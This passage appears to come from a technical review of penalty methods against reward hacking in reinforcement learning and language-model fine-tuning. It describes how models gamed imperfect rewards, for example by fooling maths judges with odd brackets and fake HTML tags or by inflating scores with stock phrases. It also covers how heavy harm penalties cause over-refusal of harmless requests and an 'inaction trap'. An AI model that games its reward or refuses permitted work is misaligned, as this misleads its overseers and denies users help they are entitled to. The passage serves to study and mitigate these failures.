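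The chatbot's two penalties differ only in the type of divergence. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become, so it penalises very large increases only mildly. In the earlier example, the policy with more flattery has eight times the KL divergence of the one with more detail, and about 15 times the distance D. One of the five chatbots trained with KL still exploited its reward model. An automatic judge preferred its answers to the reference policy's only 12% of the time, while each of the five trained with χ² won at least 52% of comparisons.

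In the chatbot sweep, setting the weight too low reduced the true score far more than setting it too high. With the χ² penalty, the true score was 9.2 at a weight of 0.00008 and 16.9 at 0.0008. It then declined slowly as the weight increased, to 16.2 at 0.25, slightly below the reference.

These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by the true return it produced, which designers would not normally know. The formula is also only a rough guide. In the traffic, insulin and tomato tasks, the best weight for the occupancy penalty was 0.2σ, which the formula would give only for a correlation of 0.98.

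### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every true reward consistent with it. For each policy they work out which of these rewards would make it look worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. The resulting bound is

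true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D² − (proxy gain)²)

This penalises only movement that does not raise the proxy. With a proxy gain of 0.8 and D = 1, the remaining distance to penalise is 0.6. The minimum true gain is then +0.46 for a correlation ρ of 0.9 and −0.33 for a correlation of 0.3, up from +0.40 and −0.51. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is 0.48 for ρ = 0.9 and 3.2 for ρ = 0.3.

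The new bound is tighter, but it guarantees improvement for the same policies as the old one, because both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain is above √(1 − ρ²) × D. The worst-case method differs in which policy it selects and how large an improvement it can guarantee.

On the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case returns than the original occupancy method and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since their method trains for the worst case. For the traffic and pandemic environments, they also scored fixed policies on 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each of several correlations. Their method had a higher average return and less variation across a wide range of correlations.

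The original method was weak partly because its second network received too few updates to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably. As a result, the policy still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the second network for longer reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return.

Designers still have to supply the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. This selection doesn't use the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the real correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

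### Does staying close prevent learning?

A policy much better than the reference has to behave differently from it, so a penalty on distance also charges for improvement. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this objection and propose penalising something else. Their method maximises

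J − w‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and w is a fixed weight. ∇J is the gradient, which measures how sharply J responds to small changes in the network's parameters. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes make little difference.

The argument is that many exploits are narrow peaks in the proxy reward. For example, an automatic judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but give low marks to an almost identical answer without it. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the score must be a mistake by the judge. Such jumps are rare for a policy in a flat region, so the proxy should be more accurate there.

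Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5 language models. In the instruction-following tests, they tuned the penalty strength for each method. The first three rows below give win rates against reference answers, and the rest give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
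| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, checked by rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, checked by rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths, language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The mathematics results support the objection and show why people use the KL penalty. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8 points. When a language model judged them, training without the penalty cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, and the penalty prevented this. The judge had the correct answers, but models still learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. This difference may be why some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks that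 a rule can check.

The instruction-following runs were also stopped early, based on their win rate during training, yet the KL penalty still helped. Here the penalty seems to have improved results beyond what early stopping achieved, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so these win rates are a weaker test of true quality than the mathematics scores.

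A gentler change keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory, this only postpones the problem. Each full round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β), so two full rounds produce the same policy as one round with half the β. In the chatbot example, resetting the reference once at β = 0.5 would eventually produce the policy that flatters 88% of the time.

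Resets often worked better than a fixed reference. In summarising Reddit posts, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no value of β with a fixed reference did as well. For the strongest model tested, resets made almost no difference. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to long training between resets, which moved the policy into flatter regions.

The gradient method has no trusted policy to fall back on. Its theory assumes continuous actions, but language models choose among separate words. The theory also does not cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. If a reward model gave extra reward to every confident answer, true or false, the penalty might even steer training towards that error. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but they warn that it could.

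### Stopping at a known score

Designers can also measure where the reward model starts to mislead, and train only up to that point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method of this kind that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, and adapts it to a learned reward model:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward model's score, with no KL penalty.
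2. Plot the true score against the reward model's score during that run, and note the reward-model score at which the true score peaks. This is the proxy point.
3. Train again, staying as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing the reward model's score to the proxy point. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the target.

In the chatbot example, the true score peaks at about 1.69, when the proxy score is just under 1.9, so a proxy score of 3.75 would be a reason to stop rather than a success. With the multiplier, designers also don't need to guess β.

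A target proxy score alone isn't enough, because a chatbot could reach it by following the reference policy 82% of the time and flattering the user otherwise. Its true score would then be about 1.15, worse than the reference policy's. Penalising distance from the reference policy rules this out, because making a rare answer much more common incurs a large penalty. The resulting policy flatters less than 5% of the time.

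The method's main drawback is that it needs true evaluations. The 2025 paper used a larger reward model as the true score, but for a real product the second step requires people to judge answers from several stages of the first run. It can use far fewer judgements than training would need, because they only have to locate the peak in the true score. Gao and colleagues' formulas might reduce the number further by predicting the peak from earlier scores.

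The proxy point may also move when the reward model, the prompts or the training method changes. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same reward model, reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. A team that reuses an old target should therefore check a fresh sample of answers near that target.

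## Penalising named behaviours in language models

A penalty on distance from a reference policy penalises every change in a language model, good or bad. If designers can describe the behaviour they object to, they can penalise that behaviour alone, provided they have a way to detect it in each answer. A program can count words, but judging whether an answer is harmful or formulaic requires a trained model or a person.

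### Charging for length

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, before they answer. Users pay for those tokens and wait for them, so the true objective includes brevity as well as accuracy.

The simplest objective is accuracy minus λ times length. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that the best length under this objective is where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. If λ is 1 percentage point per thousand tokens, the model should stop when another thousand would add less than a point, even though accuracy is still rising. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes rewarding length until accuracy levels off and penalising it only afterwards. But a length penalty is meant to make the model stop early, and this is no mistake if users value the last point of accuracy less than the tokens it takes.

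In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for longer correct answers. For each training problem, they recorded the length of the shortest correct answer so far. A correct answer within 10% of that length received a reward of 1, a longer correct answer received a smaller reward, and a wrong answer received 0. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters at different values of the smaller reward. The averages give equal weight to five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME, an American school competition.

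| Reward for a long correct answer | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 8,038 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 52.2% | 4,498 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 2,901 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 40.5% | 1,406 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 26.0% | 707 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

A break-even calculation helps explain the collapse. Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time if it reasons at length and 15% of the time if it answers quickly. When a long correct answer earns 0.5, reasoning at length is worth 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for a quick answer. When a long correct answer earns 0.3, reasoning at length is worth only 0.12, less than the quick answer. When it earns 0, a long correct answer is worth no more than a wrong one. The record may make this worse because it can only get shorter, so one lucky guess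 sets a target that sound reasoning may never meet.

The first row doesn't show how the penalty affected accuracy, since training on mathematics would probably have raised accuracy without any penalty. Bian and colleagues also report accuracy per thousand tokens, but this ratio is a poor guide to the best setting. It is 23.3 at their chosen reward of 0.5 and 61.4 at a reward of 0, where the model mostly gives short wrong answers.

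In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison by training the same small model with no length penalty, with a fixed penalty per token, and with a penalty that shrinks on harder problems. Each table cell gives accuracy and average tokens. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
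| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| No length charge | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| Fixed charge | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| Charge scaled to difficulty | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

Against the untrained model, the fixed charge seems to cost 0.4 points of accuracy. Against training without a charge, it costs 3.5. (The two runs also used slightly different algorithms, so the charge may not account for all of this.)

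Under the fixed penalty, a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer earns 0, where γ is now the penalty per token. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than being wrong. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) gives a similar warning about long correct answers whose reward falls towards zero. Another problem, which Peng and colleagues point out, is that wrong answers incur no length penalty. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, each 5,000 tokens long. The penalty cuts their reward from 1 to 0.5 and their lead over the group's average from 0.75 to 0.375, which halves the incentive to be right. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore it in this simple case.) Peng and colleagues therefore compare lengths only among correct answers and multiply the penalty by the share of attempts that succeeded.

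They argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. Their results don't fit this well. The fixed penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where it removed 78% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 9 points. On AIME, accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A second model showed the same pattern, losing 10 points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AIME. The training problems all came from competitions, so the model may have learned to write less on those and then done the same on easier problems that still needed some working.

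Other experiments found the damage where Peng and colleagues expected it. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave 53.4% average accuracy with 4,676 tokens. Giving the steps different weights reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

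A larger weight on length doesn't always produce shorter answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports overlong outputs both when the weight on length was lower than the weight on accuracy and when it was higher. The paper attributes the second result to the accuracy reward's larger scale, which meant it still dominated. That could explain why extra weight on length failed to help, but not why equal weights worked better.

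Some of the accuracy lost under a length penalty may be due to the training data. *DLER* (2025) notes that training a company's model on small academic datasets often lowers its accuracy, and that length penalties make this worse. To correct this, it merges the weights of the original model and the one trained to give shorter answers. The merged model recovered all the lost accuracy and still used 47% fewer tokens.

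A program can also measure language mixing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, tended to switch languages while reasoning. Its developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which amounts to a penalty on the share in other languages. They reported a slight loss of performance, but accepted it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

### A learned cost for harm

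No program can count harm, so designers train a model to estimate it. Dai and colleagues proposed the standard method, Safe RLHF, in 2023. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) describe it in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. People compare answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. Designers train a reward model r on the first set of comparisons and a cost model c on the second. They then use reinforcement learning to maximise r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

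With a single set of comparisons, raters have to weigh help against harm when they judge a helpful but dangerous answer, and the designers can't change that weighting later. Separate models for helpfulness and harm let the designers adjust the weighting by moving the limit on harm.

People call an answer with cost c unsafe with probability σ(c), so at a cost of zero they are equally likely to call it safe or unsafe. Ideally every answer would have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce with a neural network, so the method limits the average cost instead. Nine answers with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one with a cost of 9, which people would almost always call unsafe.

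Du and colleagues reduce the number of models to be trained from three to two. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^((r − λc)/β). Solving for c gives the difference in cost between two answers in terms of the policy's probabilities and the difference in reward. A model trained by DPO on the helpfulness comparisons supplies the difference in reward, so the harmfulness comparisons can train the policy directly.

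They also tested a version that adjusts λ during training, using a ready-made cost model to measure the current cost. These are its results at four limits, and higher is better in both columns:

| Limit on average cost | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Each loosening of the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected, but the sizes of the changes are less believable. Raising the limit by only 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, increased helpfulness by 5.7 points, almost as much as raising it from 1.5 to 1.6. This part of training lasted only 20 steps, so much of the difference may be due to chance. Harmlessness is the negative of the average cost, but the cost model that measured it was not the one that enforced the limit, so the first two columns aren't on the same scale.

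The table also conflicts with another result in the paper. With λ fixed at 3, the method scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness on the same test set, using the same scoring models. Both scores are better than the adjustable version's at the limit Du and colleagues chose, 1.495, although they report elsewhere that adjusting λ improved performance. The table is reasonable evidence of the direction of the trade-off, but designers shouldn't use it to estimate how much helpfulness is lost at a given limit.

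### Refusing too much

A language model that refuses every request does almost no harm, so a heavy penalty on harm can cause over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Similarly, a cleaning robot penalised heavily for noise can end up staying in its dock all day.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous for a child. The reward model scores a good answer 1 point higher than a refusal, but the cost model wrongly assigns the answer 0.3 more cost. If the weight on the cost is λ = 2, answering still scores 0.4 higher overall. At λ = 4, refusing scores 0.2 higher, so the same error is now enough to make refusal the preferred response.

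A lower helpfulness score doesn't reveal over-refusal, because the score also falls when the model rightly refuses to help someone build a weapon. A judge can also hide over-refusal. Du and colleagues found that harmlessness and helpfulness rose together when GPT-4 rated the models in their study. They suggest this happened because the test questions were all sensitive and GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful. Such a test is weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary requests.

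Designers therefore need to test the model on a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many it refuses. Small percentages matter because harmless requests are so common. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a higher penalty weight lowers the share of these that the model answers from 10% to 5%, while raising refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 3%. The change prevents 5 harmful answers and causes 198 more needless refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, but not if they would merely be rude. Designers can also set a second limit, such as refusing at most 2% of harmless requests, much as Roy and colleagues required their video-game character to reach its goal.

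### Writing penalties during training

Stock phrases are hard to list in advance, because designers don't know which ones a reward model happens to favour. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a second language model to find them during training. Their method, Dynalize, trains on

reward-model score − λ × (number of listed habits in the answer)

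with λ = 0.5. The list changes as training goes on:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for bad habits in answers that scored above the average for their prompt, since training already discourages the others.
2. It can add one penalty at a time, with a description that a judge can check on a single answer. It must find the habit in answers to at least two prompts, and a further check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones.
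3. A smaller and faster model checks every answer against the whole list.
4. A penalty comes off the list when no sampled answer triggers it.

Suppose the reward model gives a reply 1.8, but the reply begins with a listed filler phrase and asks three questions at once, which is also listed. With a penalty of 0.5 for each behaviour, its reward is 1.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is lower than the reward for a plainer reply that scores 1 and has no penalties.

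Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and story writing. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on human preferences between stories. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, using MindEval to rate simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6 and EQ-Bench Creative Writing to rate stories from 0 to 100. The late figures below are averages over steps 150 to 200.

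| Task and training | Reward-model score, late | Benchmark, late | Benchmark, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.39 | 3.69 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90% of the final counselling replies had at least one of the habits Dynalize had listed in its own run, and the average was over four per reply, compared with fewer than two in Dynalize's replies. Habits even spread to the private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In story writing, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum where the prompts came from rose from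 1% to 59%.

### Why a lower proxy score can be good news

In both tasks, Dynalize ended with a lower reward-model score and a higher benchmark score than training on the reward model alone. A successful repair should have this result if the reward model gives credit for both quality and certain habits, because removing the habits takes away their share of the score. For instance, a counsellor that scores 0.8 for quality and 0.12 for habits is better than one that scores 0.5 for each, but its total is 0.92 instead of 1.00. As with the cleaning robot, a fall in the proxy score does not by itself show whether behaviour has improved or worsened.

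In both tasks, the late average with Dynalize is higher than the best single checkpoint without it, so early stopping would not have done as well.

The benchmarks are proxies too, since language models do the rating. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and rated the results. If it is biased against replies that begin with "Okay", it may penalise that opening and then give higher ratings to replies that avoid it. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.45 points when GLM 5.2 did the rating, and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two models, so the result doesn't depend on GLM 5.2 alone. It could still depend on biases that language models share. The researchers did not repeat this check for the stories, and they report no ratings by clinicians or patients.

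About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural language and the absence of repeated phrases. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The benchmark therefore partly measures the habits that the penalties target. The evidence that Dynalize makes replies less formulaic is much stronger than the evidence that it improves the counselling.

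### Was 0.5 the right weight?

Baldo and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight, 0.5. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight isn't rescaled from one group of answers to the next, and a habit lowers the total reward if it adds less than 0.5 to the reward-model score. But the two reward models seem to use different scales, with average scores near 1 and near 12, so a penalty of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in the other. The most common counselling habits became rarer but never disappeared. They may have added more than 0.5 to the score, or the judge may have missed some of them. Runs at 0.25 and 1 would help to show which explanation is right.

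Overlapping penalties can also raise the effective weight. Despite the check for duplicates, four of the 20 counselling penalties are for explaining too much about how or why an exercise works. A reply that triggers three of them loses 1.5, more than the average reward-model score, even though some patients would want the explanation.

Another approach limits how much any habit can raise the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract a reference answer's score from each answer's score and apply the sigmoid function σ, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A penalty of 1 would then outweigh anything a habit could add to the reward. They used this bounded reward without behaviour penalties, and it kept win rates high for longer than the alternatives they tried. They still expect hacking to appear eventually if training continues.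 They also saw a lower proxy score and a higher win rate when they strengthened the KL penalty.

### Repairing the reward model instead

A list of exploited habits can also be used to create training data meant to improve the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed habits and a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a counsellor using the new reward model alone, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept climbing.

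Most of the new habits differed from the old ones. One was excessive brevity, with replies such as "Night." and "Talk soon." Many of the old penalties were for padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar overcorrection in widely used reward models. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, one concise (averaging 171 words) and one padded (averaging 477). An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model preferred the padded version. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove length bias, penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

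Their remedy works inside a finished reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes a score. They average h over the padded answers and over the concise ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction of length, p (scaled to length 1). They then replace h with

h − α(p·h)p

where p·h measures how far h points in that direction. At α = 1 this removes the length component completely. At 0.5 it removes half, and at 1.5 it overshoots, leaving a component half as large that points the other way. Like a penalty weight, α can be too large.

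Fein and colleagues used α = 1 for length. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the link between length and score almost disappeared. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

They also varied α for a bias towards answers that sound confident. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer the label "high confidence" on questions it gets right and a lower-confidence label on those it gets wrong. The table gives the correlation between the preferred label and whether the model was right.

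| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for the first model but eliminated most of it for the other two. Fein and colleagues suggest that when a reward model has little bias, its preference for confident labels carries real information, which the correction removes. No single strength suits every model, so designers have to test the correction on each one.

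Removing one bias from a reward model doesn't protect against the others. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier method that trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output. They found that the proxy score still rose while the win rate fell.

Fein and colleagues could not correct sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, in the same way. They tested each reward model only on questions it answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions, or did other damage. A penalty on agreement during training would have the same problem, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. The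 penalty has to apply only when the user is wrong, so computing it requires knowing the right answer.

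## Testing whether the penalty helped

The cost and the proxy return alone can't show whether a penalty helped. Dynalize lowered the proxy score while the benchmark score rose, and in CleaningGridWorld the sensor gave the same count for a robot that hid dirt as for one that delivered some of it.

### A test procedure

1. Choose an outcome measure that neither the reward nor the penalty uses.
2. Train at several penalty weights, including zero. The zero run is the baseline, so it needs the same starting model, data, demonstrations and training time as the others.
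3. Repeat every weight with several random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data.
4. Measure the outcome throughout training, and report it at the best checkpoint and at the last one.
5. Plot return, cost and outcome for every weight, not just the chosen one.

Measuring the outcome is usually the hardest part. A second language model is a poor judge if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that safety judges share a blind spot. In that study, two people also labelled 200 responses. A sample of that size can reveal a large change, but it can't distinguish a harmful response rate of 10% from one of 8%. If 10% of the 200 responses are harmful, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

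For some planning problems, a solver can compute the highest reward that any plan can earn without breaking a constraint. If a penalised agent earns much less than this, the constraint doesn't explain the shortfall, because a better plan exists that satisfies it. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such problems, including running power stations and managing stock. It counts a problem as reasonably solved if an agent comes within 35% of the best reward and keeps its violations below 25. On three problems, blending and two kinds of production scheduling, none of the eight algorithms tested met that standard.

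They also compared each algorithm's results at the end of training with its results in a separate evaluation. For P3O, the fixed-weight method that penalizes only excess cost, the two cost figures differed by more than 30% in four of the eight environments in the main comparison. Designers should therefore measure cost again after training instead of relying on the training log.

The full curve matters most when comparing two kinds of penalty, because the same weight can be mild in one and harsh in the other. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a penalty on all predicted cost with a "barrier" that penalises only the predicted cost above the remaining budget.

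| Strength | Return, all cost | Return, barrier | Cost, all cost | Cost, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.780 | 2.043 | 1.816 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.765 | 1.972 | 1.800 |
| 1.0 | 0.633 | 0.769 | 1.833 | 1.750 |

The barrier does better in every row, but the comparison across rows is more convincing. Even its weakest setting has a higher return and a lower cost than the strongest setting of the other penalty, so the result doesn't depend on matching the strengths. (The researchers changed the strength after training, so retrained models might give different curves.)

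Ramanujam and colleagues summarise each trade-off with a single score, α × return − (1 − α) × violations, and check which algorithm scores highest at 101 values of α between 0 and 1. They first rescale return and violations to between 0 and 1, which can hide serious violations. If three algorithms have violations of 0, 10 and 1,000, the rescaled values are 0, 0.01 and 1, and the second algorithm looks almost perfectly safe. They acknowledge this problem and also report the original figures.

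### Fair-Aurora

A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared network link. Aurora, a controller from 2019 that uses reinforcement learning, earns reward for throughput and pays charges for delay and lost data. It learned on links with no competing traffic, so nothing in its training encouraged it to share. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a student report from May 2026, tried to fix this with a penalty on throughput above a fair share:

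r' = r − λ max(0, x − C/N)

Here x is the controller's throughput, C is the estimated capacity of the link and N is the number of connections using it. They measured sharing with Jain's fairness index:

J = (sum of throughputs)² / (N × sum of squared throughputs)

With two connections, J is 1 when they get equal throughput and 0.5 when one gets all of it. If they get 3 and 1 megabits per second (Mbps), J is 16/20 = 0.8.

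In the main test, a penalised controller shared a simulated link with an unmodified one for 50 episodes. For comparison, Mbrice and Liu ran two unmodified controllers together.

| Controller tested | Fairness index | Its throughput (Mbps) | Competitor's throughput (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.901 | not reported | not reported |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| λ = 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
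| λ = 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| λ = 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Every penalised controller did worse than the unmodified one in the first row. If that row is left out, the penalty seems to work well up to λ = 2 and then become too strong. The report's abstract says that modest reward shaping gave the best fairness, but this is true only among the modified controllers.

The unmodified Aurora controller may not be equivalent to one trained with the penalty weight λ set to zero. Mbrice and Liu write that each of their methods changed one component of Aurora, and they trained every model for 1.6 million steps. But they also mention a phase of the penalised controller's training that used several connections. If Aurora had no such phase, either the penalty or the traffic from those connections could have made sharing worse. Training a controller in the same traffic with λ = 0 would separate their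 effects.

Chance is another possible explanation. At λ = 2, the index had a standard deviation of 0.109 across the 50 episodes, so its average has a standard error of about 0.015. The shortfall of 0.025 from the unmodified pair is small enough to be noise, but the shortfall of 0.263 at λ = 5 is too large. These standard errors reflect only how precisely the researchers measured each trained controller. They trained one controller per weight, with one seed, so nobody knows how much a second controller at the same weight would differ. Mbrice and Liu take the steady rise from λ = 0.5 to λ = 2 as evidence of a real sweet spot, but three unrelated numbers would be in rising order by chance one time in six.

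They attribute the collapse at λ = 5 to over-penalising. In the test, one controller uses the link alone for 50 steps before the other joins, and they suggest that the heavily penalised controller learned to claim capacity during that time and keep it. Varying the length of this head start would test the explanation. It is an odd case of over-penalising, though, because the controller took almost 90% of the throughput, which is the behaviour the penalty is meant to discourage.

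The weight λ may even have been too low. Aurora's original reward adds 10 for each unit of throughput. If the penalty uses the same unit, each unit above the fair share still adds 10 − λ, before any deductions for delay and loss. The penalty would then cancel the throughput reward only at a weight of 10, twice the highest in the sweep.

Another of their experiments looks more like over-penalising. They raised Aurora's existing penalty for lost data from 2,000 to 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, and the fairness index was 0.820, 0.873 and 0.832 respectively. At 4,000, the modified controller took 2.5 Mbps and left 1.1 Mbps. At 16,000, it took 1.1 Mbps and left 2.4 Mbps. The index was almost the same at these two settings, although the controller took too much at one and too little at the other, so designers need to look at the shares as well.

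### A different competitor

Mbrice and Liu then paired the controllers with TCP CUBIC, a widely used controller that follows hand-written rules.

| Controller tested | Fairness index | CUBIC's throughput (Mbps) | Tested controller's throughput relative to CUBIC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.621 | 0.32 | 9.5 times |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 13.0 times |
| Loss charge of 8,000 | 0.722 | 0.45 | 5.2 times |

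The penalty weight chosen in tests against Aurora made sharing with CUBIC worse, while the higher penalty on packet loss made it better. CUBIC is also a more useful test because sharing with it was seriously unfair to begin with, whereas two Aurora controllers already shared fairly evenly, which left little for a penalty to improve.

None of the four penalised controllers shared with Aurora more evenly than a second Aurora did, and the one trained at λ = 5 shared badly. The controller chosen from the sweep also treated CUBIC worse than unmodified Aurora did. Total throughput in the main test stayed between 3.51 and 3.56 Mbps, so the penalties didn't waste capacity. The results don't show that the penalty improves fairness or that λ = 2 is the best weight, and they don't explain why the controller trained at λ = 5 failed.

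Other work also suggests repeating the sweep in each new setting. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safety filter corrected an agent's unsafe actions, and the agent learned from a penalty to need fewer corrections. Every weight helped in two tasks, but only higher weights helped with a simulated quadrotor. A low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal.

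### Over-penalising and inaction

The simplest sign of over-penalising is a system that stops acting. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained language-model agents on tasks with rules about how to do the work, such as checking a precondition before acting. When they removed the reward for finishing the task and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero for every random seed.

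The trap can also appear when the outcome reward is still there. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task four times under GRPO and fails every time. Two attempts break a rule and score −λ. The other two score 0, one by working carefully and one by doing nothing. Training then favours careful work and doing nothing equally, but doing nothing is much easier to learn.

A fall in violations therefore means little unless the system is still working. Li and Shi checked this on a benchmark of command-line tasks, using a model with 4 billion parameters and five seeds:

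| | Outcome reward only | With a penalty for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

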